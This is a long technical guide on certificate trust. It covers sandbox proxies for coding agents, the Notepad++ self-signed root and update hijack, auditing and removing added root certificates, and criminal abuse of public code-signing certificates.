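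**Sandboxes for builds and coding agents.** A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and run code. Operators often isolate agents and automated builds in a container and send all their traffic through a proxy. The proxy can block unapproved addresses, keep a log and add passwords that the agent never sees. To do this for encrypted requests, the proxy needs its own certificate authority, whose root the container must trust.

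A sandbox's proxy is a reasonable use of a custom root, because the container can be the only thing that trusts the root. The proxy should create a new private key for each sandbox and keep it outside the container, where code inside can't read it. The root should be installed when the container starts, because a root built into the container's image can end up in production. Developers have no reason to install the root on their own machines.

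The proxy can still alter anything the container downloads, so builds should check packages against the hashes in the project's lock file, which records the exact version of each one. Some developers respond to certificate errors in these setups by turning off certificate checking, which is worse than trusting the root because anyone on the network path can then replace a download.

### Notepad++ creates its own root

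Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows, maintained by Don Ho. Its public code-signing certificate expired before version 8.8.2, so Ho released that version unsigned, and many users reported that antivirus programs had flagged it. Version 8.8.3, released on 9 July 2025, was signed under the project's own certificate authority. The announcement (Notepad++, 2025) explained how to add the root to the trusted roots of the whole machine, and told users to ignore any Windows message that the certificate was invalid.

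Most users had a narrower option than installing the root. The project already published a key for GPG, a signing program that doesn't use the Windows trust store, so they could have used that key to check the installer and then dismissed the warning. An organisation with application control could have allowed the installer and the program's files by hash, but it would have had to add new entries for each release.

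The other answers were no better. Ho did not explain in the announcement how the project stored the private key. In *Notepad++ v8.8.3 Release Candidate*, a forum thread under Ho's username, donho, volunteers checked certificate details that show the root is valid until July 2055 and the signing certificate until July 2028.

The thread also shows that running a certificate authority casually is hard. Ho found errors during testing and had to recreate the root and the signing certificate. One tester couldn't find the earlier root to remove it, and the revocation list link pointed to a missing file until that tester reported it. Another saw the standard Windows warning, which advises users to confirm the thumbprint, but couldn't find the thumbprint in the manual or through Google. Ho then agreed to publish it.

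The confusion continued after the release, when a user in donho's *Notepad++ v8.8.3 Release* thread noticed that the published serial number belonged to an earlier root. Ho corrected it. The released root's thumbprint began with c80539ff, but the tester had seen one beginning with c4e7785b. People who tried the test versions may therefore have more than one Notepad++ root to remove.

Installing the root also did not reliably stop the warnings. One tester installed it in both the user and machine trust stores, and their company's antivirus program still flagged the editor. After the release, another forum member advised waiting for antivirus vendors to update their information. That member had checked the installer on VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus programs, and only one of 72 flagged it. VirusTotal does not check users' trust stores, so that result did not depend on anyone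 installing the root.

Ho had reason to complain about the public system. A volunteer project may have no legal identity for a certificate authority to verify, and Ho had to register a nonprofit organisation to get a certificate in the project's name from GlobalSign, a public authority. When version 8.8.7 came out on 20 October, Notepad++ (2025) reported that the certificate cost €647 for three years. The identity checks delayed an honest project for months but did less to stop customers of the underground vendors that Kozák and colleagues observed. Ho also objected to requesting a new certificate every three years, and since March 2026 the 460-day limit has required more frequent replacements.

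Ho's workaround moved the burden to users, though, who took on a machine-wide risk for one text editor.

The project took a while to retire its root. Version 8.8.7 deliberately carried both GlobalSign's signature and the project's own, as a contributor explained in donho's thread *Notepad++ release 8.8.7 (signed with a legitimate certificate)*. In a note added to the July announcement on 3 December, Ho recommended that users remove the root. The project stopped using its own certificate with version 8.9 on 27 December, when Notepad++ (2025) "strongly" recommended removing the root.

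### The hijacked updates

During the same months, attackers were redirecting some of the project's updates. In a February 2026 statement, reprinted in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), Ho traced this to a shared server at the project's hosting provider. Several researchers thought the attackers were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The Notepad++ updater, WinGUp, fetches a small file of instructions from the project's website, reads a download address from it, then downloads and runs the file at that address. The attackers gave selected users a different address, so the genuine updater launched a malicious file. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes attacks on about a dozen machines, including some at a government organisation in the Philippines and a financial organisation in El Salvador.

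According to NVD's *CVE-2025-15556* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, Notepad++ versions before 8.8.9 did not cryptographically verify either the update instructions or the installer. On 12 February 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. To get from the hosting provider to users' computers, the attackers needed an updater that would run whatever it downloaded. Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) states that they exploited no flaw in the application itself, which is true only of how they got into the hosting provider.

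Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* (2026) gives the dates of the main repairs, which overlap with the changes in signing:

| Date | Signing | Update service |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | The hijack begins |
| 9 July | Version 8.8.3 uses the project's own root | |
| Late July | | Kaspersky sees the first malicious update |
| 2 September | | The attackers lose access to the server but keep stolen credentials |
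| 20 October | Version 8.8.7 adds a GlobalSign signature | |
| 10 November | | The attack ends, according to a security expert who worked with Ho |
| 18 November | | Version 8.8.8 accepts downloads only from GitHub |
| 2 December | | The attackers lose their remaining access, according to the hosting provider |
| 9 December | | Version 8.8.9 checks the installer's signature and certificate |
| 27 December | Version 8.9 drops the project's own certificate | |
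| February 2026 | | Version 8.9.2 requires signed update instructions |

### Did the root cause the hijack?

Some press coverage conflated the two stories. heise online's *Notepad++ updater installed malware* noted that the project's self-signed certificate was available on GitHub and said this made it possible to create manipulated updates. heise online's later article, *Notepad++ Update to clean up self-signed certificate remnants*, again attributed the attacks partly to self-signed certificates.

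A root certificate contains only the public key, so publishing it does not let other people sign with it. Ho had to publish it for anyone to check a release. Ho's statement, Kaspersky's analysis and the NVD entry contain no report that anyone stole the private key or used it to sign malware. The hijack began before the project released anything under its own root. The updater didn't verify installers, so it would have run a malicious file whichever certificate the project used.

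Heise's account does contain a fair point about warnings. On a computer without the root, Windows reported an unknown publisher for the genuine version 8.8.3, just as it would for a fake. Users who got used to dismissing that message lost one way of noticing a malicious installer.

The compromised server created another risk, largely unrelated to the published key. Ho offered the root for download on the project's website from July, and the attackers had access to the hosting server until 2 September. If the certificate was on that server, they could have replaced it and any thumbprint beside it with their own. None of these accounts reports that they did. Still, someone who downloaded the root from the website that summer should look for any unfamiliar root added at the time, as well as the one with the published thumbprint. The project also kept a copy of the root on GitHub, so users could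 compare the two.

The project could have stopped the hijack without a certificate from a public authority by putting its own public key inside the updater and having the updater reject any installer that key did not verify. This is called pinning, and it would have protected existing users without adding anything to the Windows trust store. It would not have helped with a first installation, or if someone had stolen the private key.

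Ho calls the update process in version 8.9.2 "effectively unexploitable", Help Net Security reported. The new checks close the route these attackers used, but someone who stole the project's signing key might still get past them. A contributor to donho's *Notepad++ v8.9.2 Release* thread says some users have since installed the editor without the updater, which the contributor considers misguided. Those users avoid the old danger but have to find and install security fixes themselves.

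Anyone still running a version older than 8.8.9 should download the current installer by hand, because the old updater can't verify its own replacement. If they also installed the project's root, they need to remove it separately.

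## Finding and removing added roots

An added root usually remains after the program that installed it is removed. Nothing on the screen shows that the root is there, so someone has to look for it.

### How common added roots are

The largest count comes from China, where the maker of 360 Secure Browser collected certificate chains from volunteers for five months in 2020. The browser then had more than 100 million monthly users. In *Rusted Anchors*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) searched these chains for "hidden" roots, meaning roots on none of the public lists of Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple. The browser also recorded whether each volunteer's computer accepted the chain, which researchers cannot see by scanning websites from outside.

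The paper reports 1.17 million hidden root certificates, each trusted by at least one volunteer's computer. About 4.67 million computers trusted at least one hidden root, and hidden roots appeared in 0.54% of 41 billion encrypted web visits. The paper gives no total number of volunteers, so these figures don't show what share of computers had an added root. For more than 95% of the affected computers, hidden roots appeared in less than 0.01% of visits, but for 0.28% of them, hidden roots appeared in more than 90%.

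Zhang and colleagues sorted the 1.17 million certificates by owner's name into 5,005 groups, which they treat as organisations. One group contained more than 254,000 certificates, all named "Certum Trusted NetWork CA 2". The name resembles that of Certum, a genuine authority, which writes "Network" with a lowercase w.

Eleven of the 100 largest groups imitated known authorities in this way. One of them used the name "VeriSlgn", with an l in place of the second i. These 11 groups accounted for about 87% of the visits that involved a hidden root, and they reached about 2.8 million computers. Of the other large groups, 50 belonged to companies, government bodies and similar organisations that ran their own authorities, and 24 belonged to programs such as VPNs and traffic filters. The researchers could not identify the remaining 15.

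Only 0.25% of the chains from imitations produced a certificate error, compared with over 75% of the chains from organisations' own authorities, where outdated signature algorithms caused most of the errors. The absence of warnings therefore doesn't show that a user's trust store is clean. The operators of the imitations are mostly unknown. Two security companies' malware records linked 43 of the more than 817,000 certificates to trojans, adware and hidden cryptocurrency miners.

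These figures come from volunteers using one browser in one country during the first half of 2020, and software common in China at the time may explain much of the large share of imitations. The browser recorded only web connections, so a root used only to sign programs would not appear in the data. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2014 test that found interception on 0.2% of connections to Facebook, but it measured something different, so the two percentages don't show that interception rose.

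Nobody seems to have repeated the count on this scale. A 2024 survey by Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues still listed the 2020 data for hidden roots. The University of Virginia's *Certificate Chain Structure and Usage Analysis* reports that about 60% of the domains retested had switched from issuers outside the public databases to public ones such as Let's Encrypt. If that holds more widely, fewer websites have a reason to ask visitors to install a root. But the researchers examined the certificates that servers send, so their results don't show which roots users' computers trust.

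### Banking software in South Korea

In South Korea, many people add roots because their bank requires it. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2025), Yun, Jeong and colleagues examined seven security programs that the country's largest banks make customers install. The programs encrypt keystrokes, filter network traffic, manage login certificates or collect details about the computer to detect fraud. They are no longer required by law, but 11 of the 17 largest banks still didn't let customers log in without them.

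The researchers watched how bank websites used the programs, took the programs apart and fed them malformed data. They found 19 vulnerabilities. Two of the programs meant to stop others from recording keystrokes could be used to record them, and a third program let a malicious web page run code on a computer. The makers have since fixed some of these flaws but only reduced the risk from others, partly because a full fix would also require each bank to change its website.

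All seven programs install a root. Each runs a small web server on the customer's computer, and the bank's web page communicates with it over an encrypted connection. That server needs a certificate, but public authorities don't issue them for "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, so the makers created their own authorities. Yun and colleagues think this reason no longer applies, because the major browsers now let a secure page contact localhost without encryption.

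How dangerous each root is depends on where its private key is kept. Three programs create a new root on each computer, so a key stolen from one customer can't be used against another. The other four install the same root on every computer. One of those four also creates a new server certificate during installation, so its installer has to contain the root's private key. The researchers extracted that key and used it to sign a certificate for google.com. Any computer that still has the root will accept that certificate, even if the program has been uninstalled.

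Only two of the seven programs remove their root when the user uninstalls them. The other five leave it in place, so a corrected version doesn't help someone who deleted the program years ago. In a survey of 400 people, about two-thirds said they removed such software with the Windows uninstaller or the program's own. Yun and colleagues warn that these methods leave root certificates behind.

The researchers also checked 48 computers and found an average of nine such programs on each, with 24 on one. More than half of the participants had versions from 2022 or earlier. Most participants were in their twenties and answered a call from the researchers' institution or social networks, so the sample doesn't represent the country. The researchers counted programs, but a count of leftover roots would have been more useful here.

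### Listing roots and comparing them with the vendor's list

An audit starts by listing the roots that the whole machine trusts and those that each user account trusts. An administrator who queries the user roots from their own account sees only their own additions, so they have to repeat the query for every user.

| System | Where to find the roots | How to spot additions | Keys and certificates for software |
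|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | `certlm.msc` for the machine, `certmgr.msc` for the current user | `sigcheck -tv *` for the machine, `sigcheck -tuv *` for the user | Trusted Publishers and Trusted People, in the same two consoles |
| macOS | The System and login keychains, in Keychain Access | `security dump-trust-settings`, with `-d` for machine-wide settings | None; Gatekeeper ignores added roots |
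| Debian and Ubuntu | `/usr/local/share/ca-certificates` and `/etc/ssl/certs` | `dpkg --verify ca-certificates` shows changes to the supplied files | `/etc/apt/keyrings` and `/etc/apt/trusted.gpg.d` |
| Fedora and Red Hat | `/etc/pki/ca-trust/source/anchors` | `rpm -V ca-certificates` shows changes to the supplied files | `rpm -q gpg-pubkey` |

Sigcheck, a free Microsoft tool, does the comparison on Windows. According to Microsoft's *Sigcheck v2.90*, the tool downloads the list of trusted roots and shows only valid certificates that don't lead to a root on that list. On a machine without internet access, it can read a copy of the list from the current folder. It checks every certificate store, not only the root store, so the auditor has to read the heading above each entry. The sample output in *Check Windows for spurious certs*, from a computer with Superfish and the web-debugging tool Fiddler,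 begins with the user's personal certificates, which are not trust anchors.

A technical note from the SANS Internet Storm Center shows how to browse the same stores in PowerShell through a virtual drive named `CERT:`. A user's list normally includes the machine's roots, because accounts inherit them, so any root that appears only in the user's list is that user's own addition.

On Linux, the first comparison should be with the distribution's own package. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) found that Android, Node.js and the Linux systems it studied all take their roots from Mozilla's collection, but often customise them and update them slowly. A difference from Mozilla's current list may therefore come from the distributor.

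Vendors' lists also change, sometimes quickly. In October 2026 a researcher found that eight intermediate certificates from the Indian authority eMudhra had private keys with values below 256, so anyone could find them by trying every value. Two of the eight were for signing code, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). Microsoft removed six of eMudhra's roots that month and began removing the other ten on 16 November (Microsoft, 2026). An audit that uses an old copy of the list would pass those roots, while one that uses a new copy may report them as differences even though nobody using the machine added them.

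Old roots can remain on computers for years after such a decision. Zhang and colleagues found 23 roots still in use that vendors or technical reports had publicly declared revoked, and more than 34,000 computers trusted them.

### Roots inside browsers and programming tools

The audit also has to cover programs with their own bundles, because they can trust roots that aren't in the system's list. Cybernews' *eMudhra quits issuing trust certificates after blunder triggers Java and Python updates* reported that, after the eMudhra discovery, Oracle had to issue emergency updates for Java, and Python's security team told developers to update their tools and rebuild containers. A container keeps the roots that were in its image, so removing a root from the computer that runs it doesn't remove that root from the container.

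In Firefox, the certificate manager under "Privacy & Security" has an "Authorities" tab. It labels Mozilla's roots "Builtin Object Token" and those that someone imported "Software Security Device". Chrome on Linux reads a separate database in the user's home folder, which `certutil -L -d sql:$HOME/.pki/nssdb` lists. (Windows has a different tool that is also called certutil.)

For Java, `keytool -list -cacerts` shows the bundle for one copy of Java. Many computers have several copies, and each needs its own check. For Python, `python -m certifi` prints the location of a widely used bundle, which the auditor can compare with a fresh download of the same version. The auditor should also look for the environment variables `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` and `SSL_CERT_FILE`, any of which can point a program to another file of roots.

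### Explaining each difference

Any root that isn't on the vendor's list should have a known owner and a reason for being installed. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 95% of the computers that trusted a hidden root had only one, so a home user will probably have few to account for.

The auditor should compare thumbprints because the name in a certificate is unreliable, as with the false VeriSign roots. A root's location is more useful than its name for working out where it came from. In the Windows console, an option to show physical stores separates roots that arrived through Group Policy, which companies use to send settings to their computers, from those that someone added on the computer itself. The time a root was added can often help identify the program that added it. Windows doesn't display this time, but the auditor can export the root's registry key as a text file from Registry Editor.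 The file includes the time of the key's last change, which the auditor can compare with installation dates.

Suppose an administrator at Larkmoor, an invented company with 140 laptops, audits one that belongs to an accountant. Most of the entries match the company's records, but three roots remain:

| Root | Where it is | What the administrator finds | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor Gateway CA 2 | Machine store, through Group Policy | The same thumbprint on all 140 laptops; the network team replaced its proxy's root in May and forgot to record it | Legitimate: keep and record |
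| Pellbrook Bank Secure Login | Machine store | It arrived in the same minute as a banking program that the accountant uninstalled last year; nobody at Larkmoor knows who holds the key | Leftover: remove |
| VeriSlgn Class 3 Root | The accountant's own store | It arrived at 02:14 last Tuesday, with no matching installation; no other laptop has that thumbprint | Probable malware: investigate before removing |

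The gateway root is still enabled for every purpose, so the administrator changes the policy to allow only server authentication, which is all the proxy needs.

The bank's root is easy to remove because nothing uses it any more. If the accountant still needed the program, the administrator could move it to a separate computer or virtual machine used only for banking.

For the third root, the administrator should disconnect the laptop and save a copy of the certificate and a record of running programs before deleting anything. The other 139 laptops may still be affected, even though the thumbprint wasn't found on them. Zhang and colleagues examined 104 heavily affected computers and found that three had received more than 20 roots in succession from the same imitator, each lasting a day or less on average. The administrator should therefore search the other laptops for the misspelt name as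 well. The accountant should use a different device to change any passwords used on the laptop, including those used before that Tuesday, because something else may have arrived before the root.

### Removing a root without breaking anything

On 30 April 2026, an update to Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, made it mistake two genuine root certificates from DigiCert, a large public certificate authority, for a trojan. Some administrators reported that Defender had removed the certificates, DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4 (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). A government alert, *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), warned that this could disrupt both encrypted connections and checks on signed software.

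Users who saw a "severe" trojan warning thought their computers were infected. iTnews reported in *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) that Microsoft acknowledged the error and released a corrected update that restored the certificates. Writing for DigiCert, Hanspal (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that the company's roots were secure and that users only had to update Defender. Microsoft did not explain the cause at first. Some researchers suspected a connection with an intrusion at DigiCert that April, but the two roots were not involved in it.

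Someone who rushes an audit could make the same mistake. An unfamiliar name or an antivirus alert justifies checking the thumbprint against the vendor's current list, but not deleting the root. Windows users can check whether both DigiCert roots came back by running `certutil -store AuthRoot` and looking for their names.

Before removing a root, the administrator should export the certificate and note its thumbprint and store, so they can put it back. Next they should uninstall or reconfigure the program that depends on the root. In a company, it makes sense to remove the root from a few machines first, including some with unusual software, and wait several days before doing the rest.

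Before a company retires its own root, it should re-sign any programs it still uses that were signed under that root. Once the root is deleted by hand, those programs will fail the next time Windows checks the chain, even if their signatures were timestamped before the deletion. Microsoft says that when it disables a root on its own list, signatures timestamped before that date still pass.

The removal itself has to follow the route by which the root arrived:

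- On Windows, delete a local root in the console. If it came through Group Policy, delete it from the policy, because the laptop will otherwise receive it again.
- On macOS, delete the root in Keychain Access, or remove the configuration profile if a management system installed it.
- On Linux, delete the file from the folder of added roots, then run `update-ca-certificates --fresh` on Debian and Ubuntu or `update-ca-trust` on Fedora and Red Hat.

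Windows also has an Untrusted Certificates store, which overrides the root store. Copying a dangerous root there blocks it even if a program installs it again. This is also the way to reject a root on Microsoft's own list, since Windows may download a deleted root again when it next needs one. The block doesn't stop a program that generates a new root each time.

### What removal does not undo

Removing a root changes the result of later checks but doesn't remove files that arrived while the root was trusted. A program already on the disk will usually still start, because Windows doesn't require a valid signature for every program it runs, and a background service can keep running. The administrator should list the files that arrived between the root's first appearance and its removal, check their signatures, and delete any that chain to the removed root unless there is an explanation for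 them.

Removing a root also leaves in place any permissions that people granted because they trusted a signature. An application-control rule that allows a file by its hash still works because it doesn't refer to the root. The same is true of antivirus exclusions and firewall rules that name a program or folder. A leftover entry in Trusted Publishers has no effect while its root is missing, but it will work again if the root is added again.

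Some programs reinstall a root after an administrator removes it. An updater may check for its root each time it runs, and a login script or an old disk image can also restore one. A search by thumbprint can miss related roots, because many certificates can share one key. In 144 of the groups that Zhang and colleagues studied, every root certificate in the group used the same key, and two kinds of security software shared keys this way across more than 7,000 certificates. If a shared key leaks, the administrator has to find every certificate that uses it.

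### Watching for new roots

Auditing again after the next restart, and once more after the next software updates, will catch most programs that restore a removed root. Larger organisations can set up an alert instead. Windows keeps its roots in the registry, and Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool, can record changes there as events 12 and 13. Splunk's *Detection* uses these events to find new certificates.

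Elastic's *Creation or Modification of Root Certificate* is a ready-made alert for another monitoring system. Elastic advises adding exceptions for programs that legitimately inspect encrypted traffic. One published version of the alert covers four machine-wide registry locations, so a root in one user's store would not trigger it. The administrator should add the matching locations for user accounts. MITRE recommends watching Macs for the command `security add-trusted-cert` and for changes to the system keychains.

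Windows can also stop ordinary users from adding roots. According to MITRE, an administrator does this by setting the Flags value to 1 in the ProtectedRoots registry key, under the machine's certificate policies. Editing this setting by hand is risky for two reasons. Flags is a sum of separate options, and its default since Windows Vista is 32, according to Microsoft's *Demystification of the ProtectedRoots Registry Key*. Replacing 32 with 1 would switch the 32 option off, while 33 keeps both options on. The article also says that Microsoft moved the key to a different part of the registry, which conflicts with the location MITRE gives.

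Group Policy avoids both problems. Under "Public Key Policies", the "Certificate Path Validation Settings" include a checkbox that allows trusted roots from users' own stores. Clearing it makes Windows ignore those roots, including existing ones, so the administrator should first find out whether any developer or internal tool relies on one. The setting doesn't restrict administrators or the installers they approve, and it doesn't affect roots that a user adds to Firefox's own store or to a copy of Java.

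## Judging software signed under a public authority

A computer with no added roots still accepts programs signed under any public authority on its vendor's list. Criminals regularly obtain such signatures, and Windows then shows a verified publisher for their malware, as it does for legitimate programs.

### How malware gets a valid signature

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined 3.2 million signed Windows files that at least three antivirus engines had flagged. About 1.33 million were clearly malware, and the rest were unwanted programs such as adware. Of the malware files, 82% had a signature that didn't match the file or that Windows couldn't read, often because the attacker had copied it from other software. Fewer than 1% chained to a root the attackers had made. The remaining 17%, or 228,206 files,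 were signed with certificates from public authorities.

The small share of self-made roots doesn't show that custom roots are safe. The researchers collected files, so they couldn't tell which roots the victims' computers trusted.

Attackers get a publicly trusted signature in four main ways:

| Route | What the attacker gets | Whose name the user sees | Malware-signing certificates that Zhao and colleagues traced to it |
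|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the issuer | A certificate that the authority had approved for a customer | The customer's | Not counted separately |
| Stolen identity | A certificate in the name of a person or company that never asked for it | A real one, often obscure | 184 |
| Shell company | A certificate for a business that exists only to obtain it | An invented one | 114 |
| Stolen publisher key | The use of a genuine publisher's certificate | The publisher's | 238 |

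These counts cover fewer than 5% of the 11,797 certificates involved, because Zhao and colleagues sorted certificates by the reasons authorities gave for revoking them, and most had never been revoked. They separated stolen identities from invented ones by looking up each name in a database of registered companies. The database contained about 90% of a sample of 50 companies that they checked by hand, so some "invented" companies may be real. The study shows that all these routes except theft from the issuer were in use, but not how common each one is.

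A stolen publisher key is the hardest for a user to notice, because the name is correct and the certificate is genuine. Malware signed with stolen keys went an average of 66 days between signing and its first detection on VirusTotal, compared with 25 days for stolen identities and 39 for invented ones. The publisher often doesn't notice either, as about 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft.

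### Certificates intercepted at DigiCert

In April 2026 a criminal group obtained certificates that DigiCert had approved for its customers. DigiCert published its incident report as bug 2033170 in Mozilla's public bug tracker, and the show notes for the podcast Security Now! quote the final version at length.

The group started with DigiCert's support staff, who answer customers' questions by chat. On 2 April someone sent them a ZIP file that supposedly held a screenshot but held a program. Security software blocked four attempts, but a fifth infected an analyst's computer. DigiCert contained the infection the next day and concluded that the incident was over. On 4 April the same trick infected a second analyst's computer, which lacked the software that DigiCert used to detect intrusions. DigiCert didn't discover the second infection until 14 April.

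Support analysts could open a customer's account and see what the customer saw. They couldn't place or change orders, but they could see the initialisation codes for some certificates that were waiting for collection. These were extended validation (EV) certificates, for which an authority checks the applicant's identity more thoroughly than usual. The customer's private key has to be created inside a hardware token, so DigiCert issued the certificates in several steps:

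1. The customer ordered a certificate, and DigiCert verified the company.
2. DigiCert sent the customer a single-use initialisation code.
3. The customer typed the code into DigiCert's installer, which created a key pair on the token and sent DigiCert the public key.
4. DigiCert issued the certificate against the approved order, and the installer saved it on the token.

All the identity checks took place before the second step, after which DigiCert accepted the code as proof of the customer's identity. Anyone with the code for an approved order could therefore create keys on their own token and receive a certificate in the customer's name. The token stopped anyone from copying the private key, but that gave no protection when the token belonged to the attacker.

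DigiCert had classified the codes as ordinary workflow data, although they worked like passwords. On 14 and 15 April it changed the portal to hide them from support staff.

Outside researchers noticed the misuse first. *Introducing CylindricalCanine* (Walton, 2026) explains that they had followed CylindricalCanine's malware for years because it so often carried valid signatures. Walton's employer, the security company Expel, gave the attackers that name and considers them part of a larger Chinese cybercrime group. The researchers saw the attackers begin to use DigiCert certificates, some in the names of companies that had held DigiCert certificates before. The names included Lenovo and Kingston, which makes computer memory.

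DigiCert received the first outside report on 5 April. It gets such reports regularly, and these looked routine at first. A researcher kept describing the pattern to its support team, which prompted the wider investigation that found the second computer. DigiCert listed this as one of the ways it had been lucky.

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. It tied 27 of them to the attacker, 11 through outside reports and 16 through its own investigation, which included tracing the internet addresses that had collected certificates. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*, based on an earlier version of the report, gives the same figures.

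Later reports give larger numbers because they cover more than the DigiCert intrusion. In July Walton counted 75 certificates on the group's malware since 2024. By August that count was 77, and *Reading the certificate leaves* (Walton, 2026) added 38 that had signed a different malware family, used mostly by a related team, for a total of 115. Most of the 115 did not come from the DigiCert intrusion.

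DigiCert told customers in *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) that it had "quickly revoked" a limited number of misissued certificates. It revoked each one within 24 hours of identifying it. But by the time DigiCert found the infection on the second computer, the attacker had had access to that computer for ten days and had already used some of the certificates to sign malware.

### From selling certificates to selling signatures

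Criminals who can't break into an authority can buy a certificate. Barysevich (2018), in *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise*, reports that the first criminal use of stolen certificates observed by the security company Recorded Future was in 2011, and that they became widely available on underground markets in 2015. By February 2018, prices ran from $299 for a basic certificate to $1,599 for an EV certificate with a good rating in SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns about unfamiliar downloads.

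Kozák and colleagues studied the same trade in *Issued for Abuse*. Earlier research had found malware authors stealing certificates or applying for them directly, but by 2017 they more commonly bought them from underground vendors. Buyers often wanted to avoid SmartScreen warnings.

Walton says resale is still the usual source. Resellers apply to an authority in a company's name and sell the resulting certificate, sometimes to several buyers. One certificate was used to sign malware for a cryptocurrency-theft team in April 2024, soon after it was issued. It had still not been revoked a year later, when CylindricalCanine used it two days before it expired.

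Fox Tempest, a group that Microsoft has tracked since September 2025, sold signatures. Customers uploaded malware to its website, SignSpace, and got it back signed. The service had been running since at least May 2025. It used Artifact Signing, Microsoft's own signing service, so the certificates came from Microsoft and were valid for 72 hours. Fox Tempest set up hundreds of accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to create more than 1,000 of these certificates.

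Applicants to Artifact Signing have to prove who they are. Microsoft's threat researchers think Fox Tempest very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest*, which announced a lawsuit against the group, also mentions fabricated identities. Neither account explains how these identities passed the checks.

Customers who paid more moved up the queue. Microsoft's text lists plans at $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, but its description of the order form gives $7,500, $8,500 and $9,500. The customers included several ransomware groups. One of them, Vanilla Tempest, bought adverts that appeared when people searched for Microsoft Teams. The adverts led to an imitation download page, whose signed installer set up a backdoor and, in some cases, ransomware.

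The certificates' short life did little to protect these victims. It limits how long somebody can sign with one certificate, but timestamped signatures remain valid after the certificate expires. It also makes blocking harder, because blocking one certificate covers at most three days of Fox Tempest's output.

In May 2026 Microsoft seized the website and took hundreds of Fox Tempest's virtual machines offline. It has also revoked more than 1,000 certificates. The group responded by trying to move its customers to another signing service.

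Zhao and colleagues found unusually little malware signed with Microsoft's certificates and suggested that Microsoft might be very good at preventing abuse. Their samples end in October 2024, seven months before Fox Tempest's service is known to have started. An authority's good record can therefore go out of date within a year.

### TrustConnect passes extended validation

On 12 January 2026 somebody registered a web address for TrustConnect, supposedly a maker of remote-support software. The website had fake product documentation and fake customer statistics. In *(Don't) TrustConnect*, Proofpoint suspects that the site's creator used a language model to produce it.

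Fifteen days later, TrustConnect Software PTY LTD had a valid EV certificate with an address in South Africa. Proofpoint doesn't report whether anyone had registered a company under that name, so it may have been a legally registered shell or a business that existed only on its website. In either case, an authority accepted it under its strictest checks for software publishers.

The product was a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the victim's computer. Criminals rented it for $300 a month and received signed installers that looked like Teams, Zoom or Adobe Reader. Microsoft's *Signed malware impersonating workplace apps deploys RMM backdoors* (2026) describes how they spread the installers through fake meeting invitations and documents. Once running, the malware often installed genuine remote-support tools such as ScreenConnect, so that the attackers still had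 a way in if someone removed the trojan.

Proofpoint and Cert Graveyard, a public database of certificates found on malware, got the certificate revoked on 6 February. The authority didn't backdate the revocation, so files signed before that day stayed valid and customers could keep sending them out. By 17 February the operator was testing a replacement called DocConnect.

EV certificates used to get a new program past SmartScreen without a warning. According to Walton, Microsoft has since reduced that automatic trust, and new files now have to build a reputation over time. TrustConnect and DigiCert show why that was sensible, since someone with an EV certificate may have passed a stricter check or may have obtained a certificate meant for a company that had.

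### Public and custom roots compared

Public and custom roots fail in different ways, so mistakes by public authorities don't necessarily weaken the case against custom roots.

Public authorities often verify publishers' names using government records and commercial databases, which vary in quality. In Zhao and colleagues' data, Armenia ranked 85th for honest certificate holders but in the top three for invented identities. The owner of a custom root doesn't have to verify anyone, but within a company, the people who run the authority may know every developer personally, which is better evidence than a company register. A root from an unknown vendor offers neither a public authority's checks nor this personal knowledge.

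Public authorities are also subject to more oversight than custom roots. They undergo audits and are expected to publish reports explaining their failures. Wilson (2026) reviewed 141 such reports that were open or resolved in January and February 2026. DigiCert's report is detailed enough for other authorities to look for the same weakness in their own systems. If the key to a custom root leaks, its owner may never tell the people who installed the root.

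The rules are stricter than their enforcement. Authorities must refuse new certificates to anyone known to have deliberately signed malware. Zhao and colleagues describe an applicant who lost two certificates from Sectigo, a large authority, and then obtained 16 more from it under false identities. Sectigo eventually revoked seven of the 16.

**Revocation** is possible under public authorities, but it works poorly. Of the 11,797 certificates that had been used to sign malware, authorities had revoked only 17.6%. Windows requires the intermediate authority that issued a certificate to sign the revocation notice as well, but some authorities destroy an intermediate's private key when it expires. Zhao and colleagues found 3,789 unrevoked certificates that probably could no longer be revoked, either for this reason or because the issuer had been revoked or closed down. An organisation that manages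 its own computers can remove its custom root from all of them within days, but no one can do that for a root that thousands of strangers installed by hand.

**Breadth of harm** depends on how many computers accept a signature and how many names an attacker can sign under. A fraudulent certificate from a public authority works on nearly every Windows computer, but usually in one name. The DigiCert attacker could get certificates only for companies with approved orders. Someone who steals the key to a custom root can sign in any name, but only for machines that trust the root. At Larkmoor, the invented company, that means 140 laptops. The worst case is an attacker getting a public authority's own signing key, which would work in any name on almost every machine. The weak eMudhra keys came close to this, since two of them could sign code.

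For software from a stranger, a public certificate is the better choice, because a certificate authority has at least checked a name and can revoke the certificate. For a company's own programs, a well-kept custom root can be as good or better. But it doesn't protect the company from bad public certificates, because a computer that trusts a custom root normally still trusts all the public ones, and only an application-control policy narrows that list.

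### Checking a signed download

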